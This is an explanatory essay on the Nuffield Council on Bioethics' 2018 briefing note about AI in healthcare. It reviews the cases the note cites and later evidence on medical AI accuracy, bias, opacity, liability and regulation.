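# The Nuffield Council on Bioethics 2018 briefing note on artificial intelligence in healthcare and research

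## What the note is and which uses of AI it surveyed

*Artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare and research* is an eight-page briefing note that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics published in May 2018. The note describes how hospitals, companies and researchers were using AI, or hoped to use it, and lists the ethical questions those uses raised, but it recommends no policies.

The Council is an independent body in London that examines ethical questions in biology and medicine. It dates from 1991, when Britain had no national organisation for that work. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, paid for it alone until 1994 and has since shared the cost with the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust. The Council is best known for its inquiries, which usually take 18 to 24 months, involve wide consultation and end in a detailed report.

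Briefing notes are quicker to produce than the Council's major inquiries. In *Anticipating and responding to bioethics debates*, Joynson (2018), the Council's assistant director, explained that major inquiries took so much time and money that the Council could publish only one or two big reports a year, while bioethics kept coming up in the press and in Parliament. From summer 2017 the Council therefore put more resources into what it called an "active response" programme of discussion events, opinion articles, briefings for MPs and peers, and short notes for policy makers and journalists. The first note, on ageing research, came out in January 2018. In a later blog post, the Council acknowledged that such work lacks the depth of its major projects, draws no conclusions and makes no policy recommendations, though it might lead to something longer. The AI note does have a section headed "Conclusions",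 but it only restates the overview on the first page.

Joynson wrote that the Council chose topics by asking whether a contribution would anticipate or respond to public concern, and whether it would be timely and distinctive. Scientific advances and "political drivers" had pushed two subjects up the agenda, AI in healthcare and genome sequencing of newborn babies. On the political side, the government and industry had announced a £1 billion deal on AI in April 2018, including £300 million for research, and a House of Lords committee had just reported on the subject. NHS organisations had formed partnerships with IBM, DeepMind, Babylon Health and Ultromics. Some of these were controversial, most of all the one in which DeepMind used patient data from the Royal Free Hospital in London. When the Council released the note on 15 May, its director, Hugh Whittall, said in a statement that the questions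 in it set an agenda for two new bodies, the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Nuffield Foundation, one of the Council's funders, was setting up the Ada Lovelace Institute.

The note reviews published material and has 75 numbered references. Seven people reviewed a draft: three from the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank, and one each from Wellcome, the Oxford Internet Institute, the trade association techUK and the Nuffield Foundation. None is listed with a hospital, medical college or patients' group. The references show signs of haste. Endnote 70 is meant to support a sentence about the Council's earlier advice on privacy, but it cites two documents about IBM security products, which would fit much better in the next paragraph, on cyber-attacks.

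### Definitions and the nine issues

The Council noted that AI has no agreed definition. It used the term broadly, for computing technologies that "resemble processes associated with human intelligence", such as reasoning, learning, sensory understanding and interaction. Most applications were "narrow", able only to do a specific task or solve a problem defined in advance.

The Council described machine learning as the most successful kind of AI in recent years and the basis of many of the applications already in use. A machine-learning system derives its own rules from examples, called training data, instead of following instructions written by a programmer. For example, to build a system that spots pneumonia on chest X-rays, developers supply thousands of labelled X-rays, and the software adjusts itself until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The system's quality therefore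 depends heavily on which examples were used and who labelled them. The Council also stressed that newer systems could handle untidy material such as images and ordinary written language, both of which are common in medicine.

The note's overview lists nine ethical issues. AI may make wrong decisions, it may be unclear who is responsible when AI has supported a decision, and people may struggle to validate a system's output. Training data can carry biases, and sensitive data need protection. The public has to be able to trust the technology. Patients may lose dignity or human company, health professionals may find their roles and the skills they need changing, and people may use AI maliciously. The body of the note combines responsibility and validation, so it covers the nine issues under eight headings. It also includes short passages on governance and the future of AI.

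### Five groups of applications

Before discussing ethics, the Council surveyed the uses of AI and sorted them into five groups, beginning with the organisation of care. Its main example of the first was IBM's Watson Care Manager, which Harrow Council in north-west London was piloting. The system matched people who needed social care with suitable providers within their allotted budgets, and drew up individual care plans. Alder Hey Children's Hospital in Liverpool was working with IBM on an app that would answer young patients' questions and identify their worries before a visit.

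AI was attractive in medical research because it could analyse large and varied collections of data quickly. The Institute of Cancer Research's canSAR database combines patients' genetic and clinical data with findings from the scientific literature, and uses AI to predict which molecules new cancer drugs might target. A "robot scientist" named Eve was meant to make drug discovery faster and cheaper. The Council also thought AI could help search the scientific literature and match patients to clinical studies.

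Clinical care took up the most space of the note's topics. Medical imaging came first because hospitals had been storing scans for years, so training data already existed. The Council thought AI could cut the time and cost of reading scans, which might allow doctors to take more of them, and reported promising results for pneumonia, breast and skin cancers, and eye diseases. At the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford, doctors were testing a system from the company Ultromics that analyses echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart) for signs of coronary heart disease. Other tools analysed speech for early signs of psychosis or for symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and experimental surgical robots could tie knots to close wounds.

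Patients could already use some AI themselves. Ada, a chatbot of the kind now usually called a symptom checker, asked about symptoms and offered possible diagnoses. Babylon's GP at Hand was a general practice with its own list of NHS patients, who could see a doctor by video or in person. The symptom checker was only one part of what Babylon offered, but the Council described GP at Hand as "a similar app" to Ada, on trial with a group of NHS surgeries in London. The note's examples of AI for patients also included an IBM assistant for people with arthritis, an app that checked whether tuberculosis patients were taking their medicine, and Sentrian, which monitored data from wearable sensors for signs that a patient at home was getting worse.

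The public health entry was the shortest and included no named systems. AI might help to detect outbreaks of infectious disease early or trace an epidemic to its source, such as contaminated water. Researchers had also used it to predict adverse drug reactions, which, according to a 2004 estimate, caused up to 6.5 per cent of UK hospital admissions.

Much of this depended on data that the NHS did not have in usable form. Citing the House of Lords committee, the Council pointed out that the NHS had not digitised medical records consistently, that its computer systems often could not exchange records, and that there was no common standard for record keeping or labelling data. If two hospitals record the same diagnosis in different ways, a developer must reconcile their records before training a system on both, and a system trained at one hospital may make errors on records from the other. The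 Council also mentioned the computing power that large datasets require, and doubts about how comfortable patients and doctors were with sharing health data digitally. AI also had limits unrelated to data. It could not read social cues or use context as a clinician does, and it might never possess compassion.

### The evidence behind the survey

Endnotes 19 to 39 support the survey of applications. Eleven of these 21 notes cite a page from the system's developer or from a hospital, local authority or university working on it, sometimes alongside other sources. The table lists what the Council cited for ten of the systems it described.

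| System | What the Council cited |
|---|---|
| Watson Care Manager | Harrow Council's announcement, 2016 |
| Alder Hey's patient app | The hospital's own web page, 2017 |
| canSAR | An article on The Conversation, 2013 |
| Eve | A research paper, 2015 |
| Ultromics | The company's website |
| Ada | A news item, 2017, and the company's website |
| GP at Hand | The service's own website |
| Arthritis Virtual Assistant | An IBM press release, 2017 |
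| Tuberculosis medication app | A study on the developer's website, 2017 |
| Sentrian | An article in the *British Journal of General Practice*, 2018 |

Citing company websites is defensible in a quick survey of what exists. A company's website is decent evidence that a product is on the market and of what its makers want it to do, and the Council often worded its entries as claims or aims. It wrote that Watson Care Manager "claims to offer insights" and that the Alder Hey app "aims to" identify anxieties. But a reader who does not turn to the endnotes cannot tell which systems have published results and which have only the company's own publicity behind them. Eve and GP at Hand, for example, get about the same amount of space and much the same tone.

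The imaging entry was better supported, with three research papers from 2016 and 2017 on breast cancer, skin cancer and pneumonia. All three tested software on stored images. Such a test measures how often the software agrees with labels already supplied by experts or medical records. It does not show how well a radiologist would do when using the software to screen mostly healthy people, or whether those people would be better off. For eye diseases, the Council relied only on a question-and-answer page from Moorfields Eye Hospital about its project with DeepMind.

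### What became of the systems

Babylon's GP at Hand grew fast. In August 2021 it became the first general practice in the UK with more than 100,000 patients, according to The Independent's *Firm behind NHS GP at Hand service places two divisions into administration*, although critics complained that most were young and likely to be healthy. Babylon was worth $4.2 billion at its peak, but in Sifted's *The rise — and fall — of Babylon* (2023), former senior employees said the business never covered its costs. One former employee said the NHS paid a fixed fee of about £100 per patient per year, and the founder, Ali Parsa, admitted in 2022 that Babylon lost money on every patient in the UK. According to the LSE (London School of Economics), a contract to serve Wolverhampton, a city of 300,000, ended eight years early with only 5,000 people registered.

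The company collapsed in August 2023 after a planned merger fell through and an American insurer whose plans had provided nearly half of Babylon's 2022 revenue declined to renew its contracts. Healthcare Dive (2023) reported that two American subsidiaries filed for liquidation on 9 August, each with liabilities of between $100 million and $500 million. In Britain, The Gazette's *Appointment of Administrators* (2023) records that administrators took over Babylon Group Holdings on 30 August. The American firm eMed bought most of the British business. Accounts differ on whether the sale included GP at Hand. Sifted reported at the time that it did not, but the LSE article lists GP at Hand as sold, and Pulse, a magazine for GPs, later named eMed as its owner. The parts of Babylon sold by October 2023 fetched less than $7 million in total.

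Babylon's failure as a business proves little by itself about AI in medicine. The chatbot's limited use of AI is more relevant to the Council's survey. Hugh Harvey, who worked on regulation at Babylon in 2016 and 2017, told Sifted that when he joined, the chatbot ran on an Excel spreadsheet of clinical pathways that junior doctors had written. In 2017 the company began building a model that calculated the probability of different illnesses, but doctors still typed in the probabilities. Harvey said the AI was some language processing at the start, which let the program recognise "I've got a headache" and go down the right path. This is one former employee's recollection and covers only the early years. If it is right, the core of the chatbot in that period was closer to pre-programmed instructions than to machine learning, a distinction the Council itself had drawn. The Council could not have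 learned this from the service's website.

Neither Harrow nor IBM appears to have published results from the borough's pilot. Digital Health's *IBM Watson's social care deal with NW London local authority* (2016) reported that Harrow had signed a ten-year agreement, under which Watson would also handle contracts and payments between people and their care providers. Harrow had to cut millions of pounds from its social services budget over four years. The Local Government Association's *Reducing costs and empowering citizens with help from IBM Watson Health* describes the benefits as ones the borough "expects" or "anticipates". In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell a large part of Watson Health to an investment firm, and the list of products in Healthcare Innovation's *IBM Sells Off Watson Health Assets* (2022) does not include Care Manager.

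Ultromics tested its product in a large randomised trial, which few companies do. The software, EchoGo Pro, interprets stress echocardiograms, which are scans of the heart at rest and working hard. The earlier evidence came from reader studies, in which clinicians interpret scans under study conditions. Woodward (2023), which describes the new trial's design, reported that the software had made clinicians more accurate and more confident in those studies. The trial, PROTEUS, enrolled 2,341 patients with suspected coronary disease at 20 British hospitals between November 2021 and June 2023. Doctors made decisions in the usual way for half the patients and also received the software's report for the other half. The investigators then checked whether doctors had sent the right patients for an angiogram, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries.

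The European Society of Cardiology's *PROTEUS Trial suggests AI for heart scans may benefit decision making* (2024) reports the counts. With usual care, 27 of 36 referrals were correct, and 22 patients whom doctors had not referred had a heart attack or died of heart disease within six months. With AI, 34 of 49 referrals were correct, and 19 patients whom doctors had not referred had one of these outcomes. Without the software, doctors caught 27 of the 49 patients who needed an angiogram (55 per cent), compared with 34 of 53 (64 per cent) with it. These numbers are very small, and the investigators could not show, as they had aimed to, that decisions with AI were at least not meaningfully worse. On their main measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, AI scored 0.09 higher, with a margin of uncertainty from 0.22 lower to 0.39 higher. They had needed to rule out AI scoring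 more than 0.05 lower.

The trial leaves the question open, though it did not find that the software does harm. The society's press release emphasized signs of benefit among less experienced clinicians, but those come from subgroups of a trial in which only 102 patients had the outcomes being counted. The software's two developers, one of them the trial's lead author, are also founders and shareholders of Ultromics. According to Clinical Trials Arena, American regulators cleared the company's technology in 2022 for a different purpose, diagnosing a form of heart failure.

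Breast imaging has fared far better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of a Swedish trial of 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. In the other group, software first sorted the mammograms, sending some to one radiologist and some to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers compared how many women in each group had an interval cancer, the outcome screening programmes most try to avoid. An interval cancer is one that screening misses and that comes to light before the next round or within two years of the last one.

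The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI as no worse if they could rule out a 20 per cent rise, and the upper limit of 1.18 falls just inside that margin. The result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes no difference. Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, a statistically significant difference. This improvement held across ages and breast densities and for invasive cancers, but not for cancers still confined to the place where they began. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups.

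An earlier analysis of the same trial also found that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, with 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women against 5.0, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The Council's guess in 2018 that AI could save time on scans has therefore held up in this setting, with radiologists still making the decisions. It is less certain whether the result applies elsewhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work up to 2025, noted that the gain in detection came from one randomised trial, in one country, with one AI system, and called for a second trial in another health system. The review also found that the accuracy of AI reading mammograms on its own varied so widely between studies that a new screening programme should test any system locally before relying on it.

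## Errors, unexplained outputs and accountability

The Council raised reliability, transparency and accountability in two short passages of the note, without formally defining them. As it used the words, a system is reliable if it seldom makes errors, especially errors that are hard to detect or have knock-on effects, and transparent if people can work out the logic behind its outputs. Accountability concerns who answers for a decision made with AI, and how anyone it harms can seek redress. A system can have one of these without the others. For example, software that reads 99 in 100 scans correctly may be impossible to explain, and a patient may fully understand an error and still have nobody to sue. The Council's main example of an error, about pneumonia patients with asthma, shows how the three connect, although the Council got the facts wrong.

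### The pneumonia error

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wrote that "in a 2015 clinical trial" an AI app predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to develop complications and so should be in hospital, but "erroneously instructed doctors to send home patients with asthma". The endnote cites *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, but that paper dates the events to the mid-1990s, mentions no app, and reports that the researchers never used the suspect model on patients.

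The 1990s project compared ways of predicting the probability that a pneumonia patient would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks, which combine the facts about a patient using many adjustable numbers, were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that gives each fact a single weight. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. On a second dataset of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died, the networks' AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

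The researchers also tried a method that produces rules people can read, though it was less accurate than the networks. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but one of the rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. This was true of the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

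The team concluded that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. Caruana and colleagues called this certain, but Caruana wrote only "probably" in the lecture slides *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017). The team kept the networks out of a planned clinical trial and went forward only with models they could understand, such as logistic regression. Logistic regression had also learned the pattern, but the team could correct it by changing one weight.

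The Council therefore reported that doctors had received bad advice, when researchers had foreseen the danger and avoided it. The web version of the note repeats the mistake. The Los Angeles Times (2020) was more careful, describing an error that "could have led doctors" to deprive asthma patients of extra care.

A true pattern can produce dangerous advice, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose that 20 per cent of pneumonia patients with asthma die with ordinary care and 5 per cent die in intensive care, and that the hospital sends nine in ten of these patients to intensive care.

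| Invented group | Patients | Risk of death | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, intensive care | 900 | 5% | 45 |
| Asthma, ordinary care | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| All patients with asthma | 1,000 | 6.5% | 65 |
| Patients without asthma | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |

A model given data on who had asthma, but not on who had intensive care, ranks asthma patients as the safer group because their death rate is 6.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for other patients. If the hospital acts on the ranking and stops sending asthma patients to intensive care, their risk of death goes back up to 20 per cent, and deaths among them rise from 65 to 200.

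This is confounding by treatment, in which the benefit of intensive care gets mixed up with the effect of asthma. The larger real dataset had 46 facts about each patient, including age, blood tests and X-ray findings, but no treatments. More records of the same kind would not have helped. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients in the test data had also had intensive care, and the model would have been right about them. Caruana pointed out that the same model would suit a health insurer, who wants to know what happens to patients under the usual care. A hospital deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what would happen without it. The Council blamed the app's "inability to take contextual information into account", which is close to the truth if the missing context is the treatment.

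### Why the fault could stay hidden

The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from a neural network, such as retraining it without asthma patients or deleting asthma from the data. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home too.

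That suspicion was reasonable. For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the 14,199 patients. The model gives each fact about a patient its own risk score, adds a few scores for pairs of facts, and converts the total into a probability. Experts can see each score on a graph and redraw the graph if it makes no medical sense. The model learned the asthma pattern again, along with two similar ones that the 1990s team had not noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. On these data, the readable model was no less accurate than a random forest, a method whose workings are hard to follow. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.846 for the random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The approach is harder to apply to scans, because a single pixel has no medical meaning that a doctor could check.

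No patient came to harm in the true story, so it is weaker evidence that AI is unsafe in use than the Council's version. It is better evidence of the drawbacks of opacity, because the team gave up its most accurate models when it could not inspect them. Being able to read a model's rules helps only if someone recognises a bad one. Doctors already knew that asthma was dangerous, but they might not question a false pattern about something less familiar.

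The Council gave three reasons why an AI system may be opaque. Its owner may keep it secret, it may be too complex for a human to understand, or it may keep adjusting its own rules as it learns. An owner can end the secrecy by letting a regulator or hospital inspect the system, but inspection does little to explain a system that is too complex to follow. If a system keeps learning, the version in use may also differ from the version that passed the tests. A developer can prevent this by freezing the system before release. The pneumonia networks were opaque because they were complex, so publishing their code would not have exposed the asthma pattern.

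### Does an unexplained diagnosis limit a patient's choice?

The Council also thought opacity could wrong a patient even when the AI was right. If a professional cannot explain how a system reached a diagnosis or treatment plan, the Council wrote, this "could be seen as" restricting the patient's right to make free, informed decisions. It cited an essay by Brent Mittelstadt, one of the seven people who reviewed the draft. The note gives the argument in one sentence, which leaves a premise unstated. In full it runs:

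1. Patients have a right to make free and informed decisions about their health.
2. A decision is informed only if the patient can find out how the professional or system arrived at the recommendation.
3. Patients depend on their health professional for that explanation.
4. When the system is opaque, the professional cannot give it.
5. So a patient who relies on an opaque system cannot make a fully informed decision.

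The second, unstated premise is the weakest. Patients routinely accept drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and few could follow how a radiologist recognises a tumour. To decide about a biopsy, a patient mainly needs to know what the doctors suspect, what the alternatives are, and how often the test is wrong for people like them. On this view, well-tested accuracy serves informed choice better than an explanation, particularly if the explanation is only a simplified account of what the software did.

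The pneumonia case complicates that reply, because the networks had the best accuracy scores, yet hospitals relying on them might still have sent the wrong people home. A system needs to be accurate for the decision at hand, and the surest way to measure that is a trial that follows what happens to patients, like the Swedish mammography trial. But Caruana and colleagues noted that it is usually unethical to alter or randomise patients' care just to collect cleaner data, and nobody would withhold intensive care from asthma patients to correct a dataset. Developers and clinicians therefore have a use for explanations before a system reaches patients, but it does not follow that every patient needs one in order to consent.

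Patients have a strong claim to know what a system is for. The Council worried that decision-support tools might serve cost efficiency or wider public health, which would divide clinicians' duties between those aims and their own patients. The pneumonia project is an example the Council missed. Its funder was called Cost-Effective HealthCare, and its ultimate goal was to cut costs by admitting fewer patients while keeping outcomes at least as good. Keeping truly low-risk patients out of hospital served both aims, since hospitals carry dangers of their own, but doing the same with asthma patients to save money could have been fatal.

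### What the law requires

The Council published the note in the month the GDPR took effect and highlighted two of the regulation's provisions. One gave people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions had legal or similarly significant effects. The other entitled them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Council called the scope and content of these rules "uncertain and contested". The unsettled questions included whether AI could be made intelligible and how the rules would apply in the UK. One paper the Council cited argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation.

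The EU's highest court has since found that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit too low. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, the organisation responsible must describe the procedure and principles it applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Providing an algorithm is not enough, but it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. If the organisation claims the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing rights.

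An explanation of that kind might have exposed the asthma fault. A patient told "you would have been admitted if you did not have asthma" would have had good reason to object, and so would any doctor who heard it. Someone could have produced the explanation by changing one entry and running the network again, without understanding its inner workings. But the ruling concerned credit, and because it came after Brexit, British courts may consider it but do not have to follow it.

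In Britain, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced the UK GDPR's article on automated decisions. Organisations can now make significant decisions automatically in more circumstances, provided they tell people about the decisions and allow them to comment, have a human intervene and contest the result. The ICO, the data protection regulator, described the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

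Medicine gains less of this freedom because health data are a specially protected category. An organisation may base a significant, fully automated decision on such data only if the person has explicitly consented, or if the decision meets a test of substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The ICO's draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of hospital software that sorts incoming patients by predicted risk. The rules apply if no human is meaningfully involved.

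Whether a decision counts as fully automated therefore depends on what the human reviewer does. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), also a draft, the reviewer should assess every decision before it takes effect, have authority to change it, and be trained to understand the system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". Occasional spot checks do not count. If a doctor meets this standard, the decision is not fully automated and the patient cannot rely on these particular safeguards. The requirement to understand the system's "logic" is difficult to apply to opaque systems, since it is unclear whether a doctor can meaningfully review a network that nobody understands. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the final guidance as forthcoming in November 2026. The Council's doubt about intelligibility has thus narrowed, but it remains greatest for software that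 advises doctors, the kind of AI the Council mostly described.

### Whether clinicians catch the error

Legal rules that rely on a human reviewer assume that the reviewer will notice mistakes. The Council feared that AI could lead to automation complacency, making professionals less likely to challenge errors. It cited only a popular book and a blog post, but later experiments have borne out the concern. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy among very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 per cent, which shows that expertise gives only partial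 protection. The experiment cannot show how often patients would be harmed, because it took place outside normal practice and included many more errors than a good system would make.

The Council thought employers might use AI to justify hiring less skilled staff, who could not recognise errors or do the work without computer guidance if the technology failed. Research from Poland suggests that using AI may also weaken the skills of experienced staff. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at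 least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors were experienced, which makes the result more worrying. But the study does not prove that AI caused the decline, because the researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or go without it. Changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. Three months is also too short to tell whether the effect lasts. The study is still a good reason to measure doctors' unaided performance wherever hospitals adopt such tools.

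### Patients without a clinician

A person using a symptom checker at home has no professional to catch an error. The Council worried that these apps might be too cautious and send people for unnecessary tests and treatment. Chatbots built on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can converse freely, have since taken over much of the role of these apps.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led trial in which 1,298 people in the UK received descriptions of medical situations. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use. Tested alone, the models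 named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 per cent, no better than the control group on either measure.

Much of the knowledge in the models did not reach their users, because some participants left out important symptoms and others did not pick the right suggestion from several. An accuracy score for a chatbot tested by itself can therefore badly overstate its value to the public, much as the pneumonia networks' scores overstated their value to a hospital. The participants were acting out scenarios, and newer models have replaced the three in the trial, so the exact percentages may not hold for real patients today. Better models could also learn to ask for details that users leave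 out.

Symptom checkers can also be too reassuring rather than too cautious, a risk the Council did not mention when discussing them. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* mentions research in which ChatGPT Health, an OpenAI health service, missed serious emergencies in test scenarios. False reassurance can be fatal, which is a more serious harm than the time and money wasted on unnecessary appointments.

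### Who is liable for harm

The Council asked who is accountable for decisions made by AI and how injured people can seek redress, but did not describe the existing law. Britain still has no special liability rules for medical AI. According to *AI in UK Healthcare*, by the NHS support unit Midlands and Lancashire CSU, injured patients will usually sue the clinician or the NHS trust for negligence. They must show that relying on the system, or failing to exercise judgement about it, fell below the standard of care. They can also sue the supplier under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability. They need not prove that the supplier was careless, but they must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, which is difficult when the system is opaque.

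Software may not count as a product under the 1987 Act. Mondaq's *Doctors, bots and the buck* reports the view of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, that the Act covers AI built into a physical product such as a smart fridge but generally not AI supplied on its own, as much diagnostic software is. In *“Widening gulf” between AI and the law* (2026), Medical Protection warns that clinicians could therefore bear all the legal responsibility for harm. Medical Protection defends doctors against claims and has an interest in moving liability elsewhere, but the gap it describes is real.

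When AI harms an NHS patient, it is easier to establish who pays than who is at fault. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, confirms that its indemnity schemes cover NHS care involving AI. It adds that manufacturers may be liable when a system fails, although product liability law may not cover delayed harm.

Suppose a hospital had used the pneumonia network and a patient with asthma had died after being sent home. The family could argue that any competent doctor knows asthma is dangerous and should have overruled the software's advice. The doctor could reply that the software had outperformed the alternatives in tests and gave no reasons to examine. If the doctor had instead overruled a correct recommendation, the family might sue over that. A national commission on regulating healthcare AI has asked who should be liable in each situation.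 *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (Quarterly Medical Law Review, 2026) answers that there is "no perfect solution" and that much depends on the facts of each case.

Reform is under way. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose" in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), partly because of AI. It has since published proposals in *Product liability*, including a 25-year limit for claims about harm that stays hidden. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put a revised directive into national law, according to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime?* The directive expressly treats software as a product but does not bind Britain.

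## Bias, trust, privacy, malicious use and the experience of patients

The pneumonia networks would have put people at risk because of an illness they had. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics also feared that AI would serve some people worse because of their ethnicity, sex, age or disability, or because their condition was rare. It grouped several different problems under the heading "Data bias, fairness, and equity" but did not describe a medical system that had disadvantaged anyone, though researchers have since documented several.

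### Unequal accuracy and unequal benefit

Training data may leave people out. The Council cited the House of Lords committee's warning that datasets often represent the wider population poorly, and named Black, Asian and minority ethnic people among those missing from clinical trials and research data. A high overall accuracy score can hide a system's poorer performance for such groups. Suppose a system is tested on 900 photographs of light skin and 100 of dark skin, and is right about 95 per cent of the light-skinned patients but only 65 per cent of the dark-skinned ones. Its overall accuracy is still 92 per cent.

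Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, tested three AI systems for skin disease on photographs of varied skin tones. All three did worse on dark skin, including one based on the 2017 skin cancer research that the Council had cited as promising. Retraining on the varied photographs closed the gap, so better data can correct this kind of bias.

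More data does not help if developers train the software to predict the wrong thing. The Lords committee had warned that algorithms can reflect their developers' beliefs and prejudices, but bias can also arise without prejudice. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The developers had trained it to predict what each patient would cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But the American health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software underestimated their needs. Among patients whose scores qualified them automatically, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Correcting the bias would have raised the Black share of this group from 17.7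 to 46.5 per cent.

The software did not use race as an input, so excluding it would have changed nothing. The Council cited several commentators who wanted more diversity among developers. A more diverse team might have questioned the assumption about cost sooner, but the researchers found the fault by comparing scores with patients' health. Any hospital with the records can make the same comparison.

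Language models can also recommend different care for patients because of their social group. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, varying only the description of the patient's social group. The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as the clinical details warranted. They also suggested CT and MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes. However, the study used written cases, and newer models may behave differently.

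Even an accurate system may do little for people who cannot act on its advice. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments to doctors. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the medical news site STAT that Scientific American republished, reported that South Korea's national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson most often suggested for breast cancer. At a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100 per cent of the time. Nan Chen, who managed the Watson programme at a hospital in Thailand, called the system extremely beneficial at the Mongolian hospital, but Chen's company owned most of that hospital. IBM had published no research on how Watson affected patients.

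### Doctors' trust in Watson for Oncology

The Council's example of a tool that clinicians did not trust was Watson. It wrote that "clinical trials" of Watson, "a tool used in cancer diagnosis", had reportedly stopped in some clinics because doctors outside the US lacked confidence in its recommendations and thought it reflected an American approach. The endnote cites STAT's September 2017 investigation, which supports the complaint about American bias but not the rest of the description. STAT reported that IBM had run no clinical trials of Watson's effectiveness. Watson advised on treatment for patients who had already been diagnosed. The only hospital STAT described as dropping Watson over its American bias was in Denmark, where doctors had agreed with it in about 33 per cent of cases.

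The American slant came from Watson's training, in which doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, specified how they would treat patients with particular characteristics. Watson therefore reproduced that one hospital's preferences, and it did not learn from whether patients lived or died. When a hospital elsewhere entered a patient's details, Watson showed the recommended treatment in green, alternatives in orange and treatments it advised against in red. It also found journal articles to accompany the advice, but they did not determine the recommendation.

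Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, defended this as "a very unapologetic bias", based on vast experience. That is a fair defence where no good trials exist, but doctors in Copenhagen have relevant experience as well. Watson also could not explain its choices. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean surgeon, found that it sometimes recommended a type of chemotherapy for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, and cited a study of patients whose cancer had spread there.

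The doubters had good reason for caution. Two months after the Council published its note, Fortune (2018) summarised a further STAT report on documents describing "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". The report attributed these to training on hypothetical cases instead of real patients' data. The allegations were two years old, and no patient had come to harm. IBM said the report was neither accurate nor timely.

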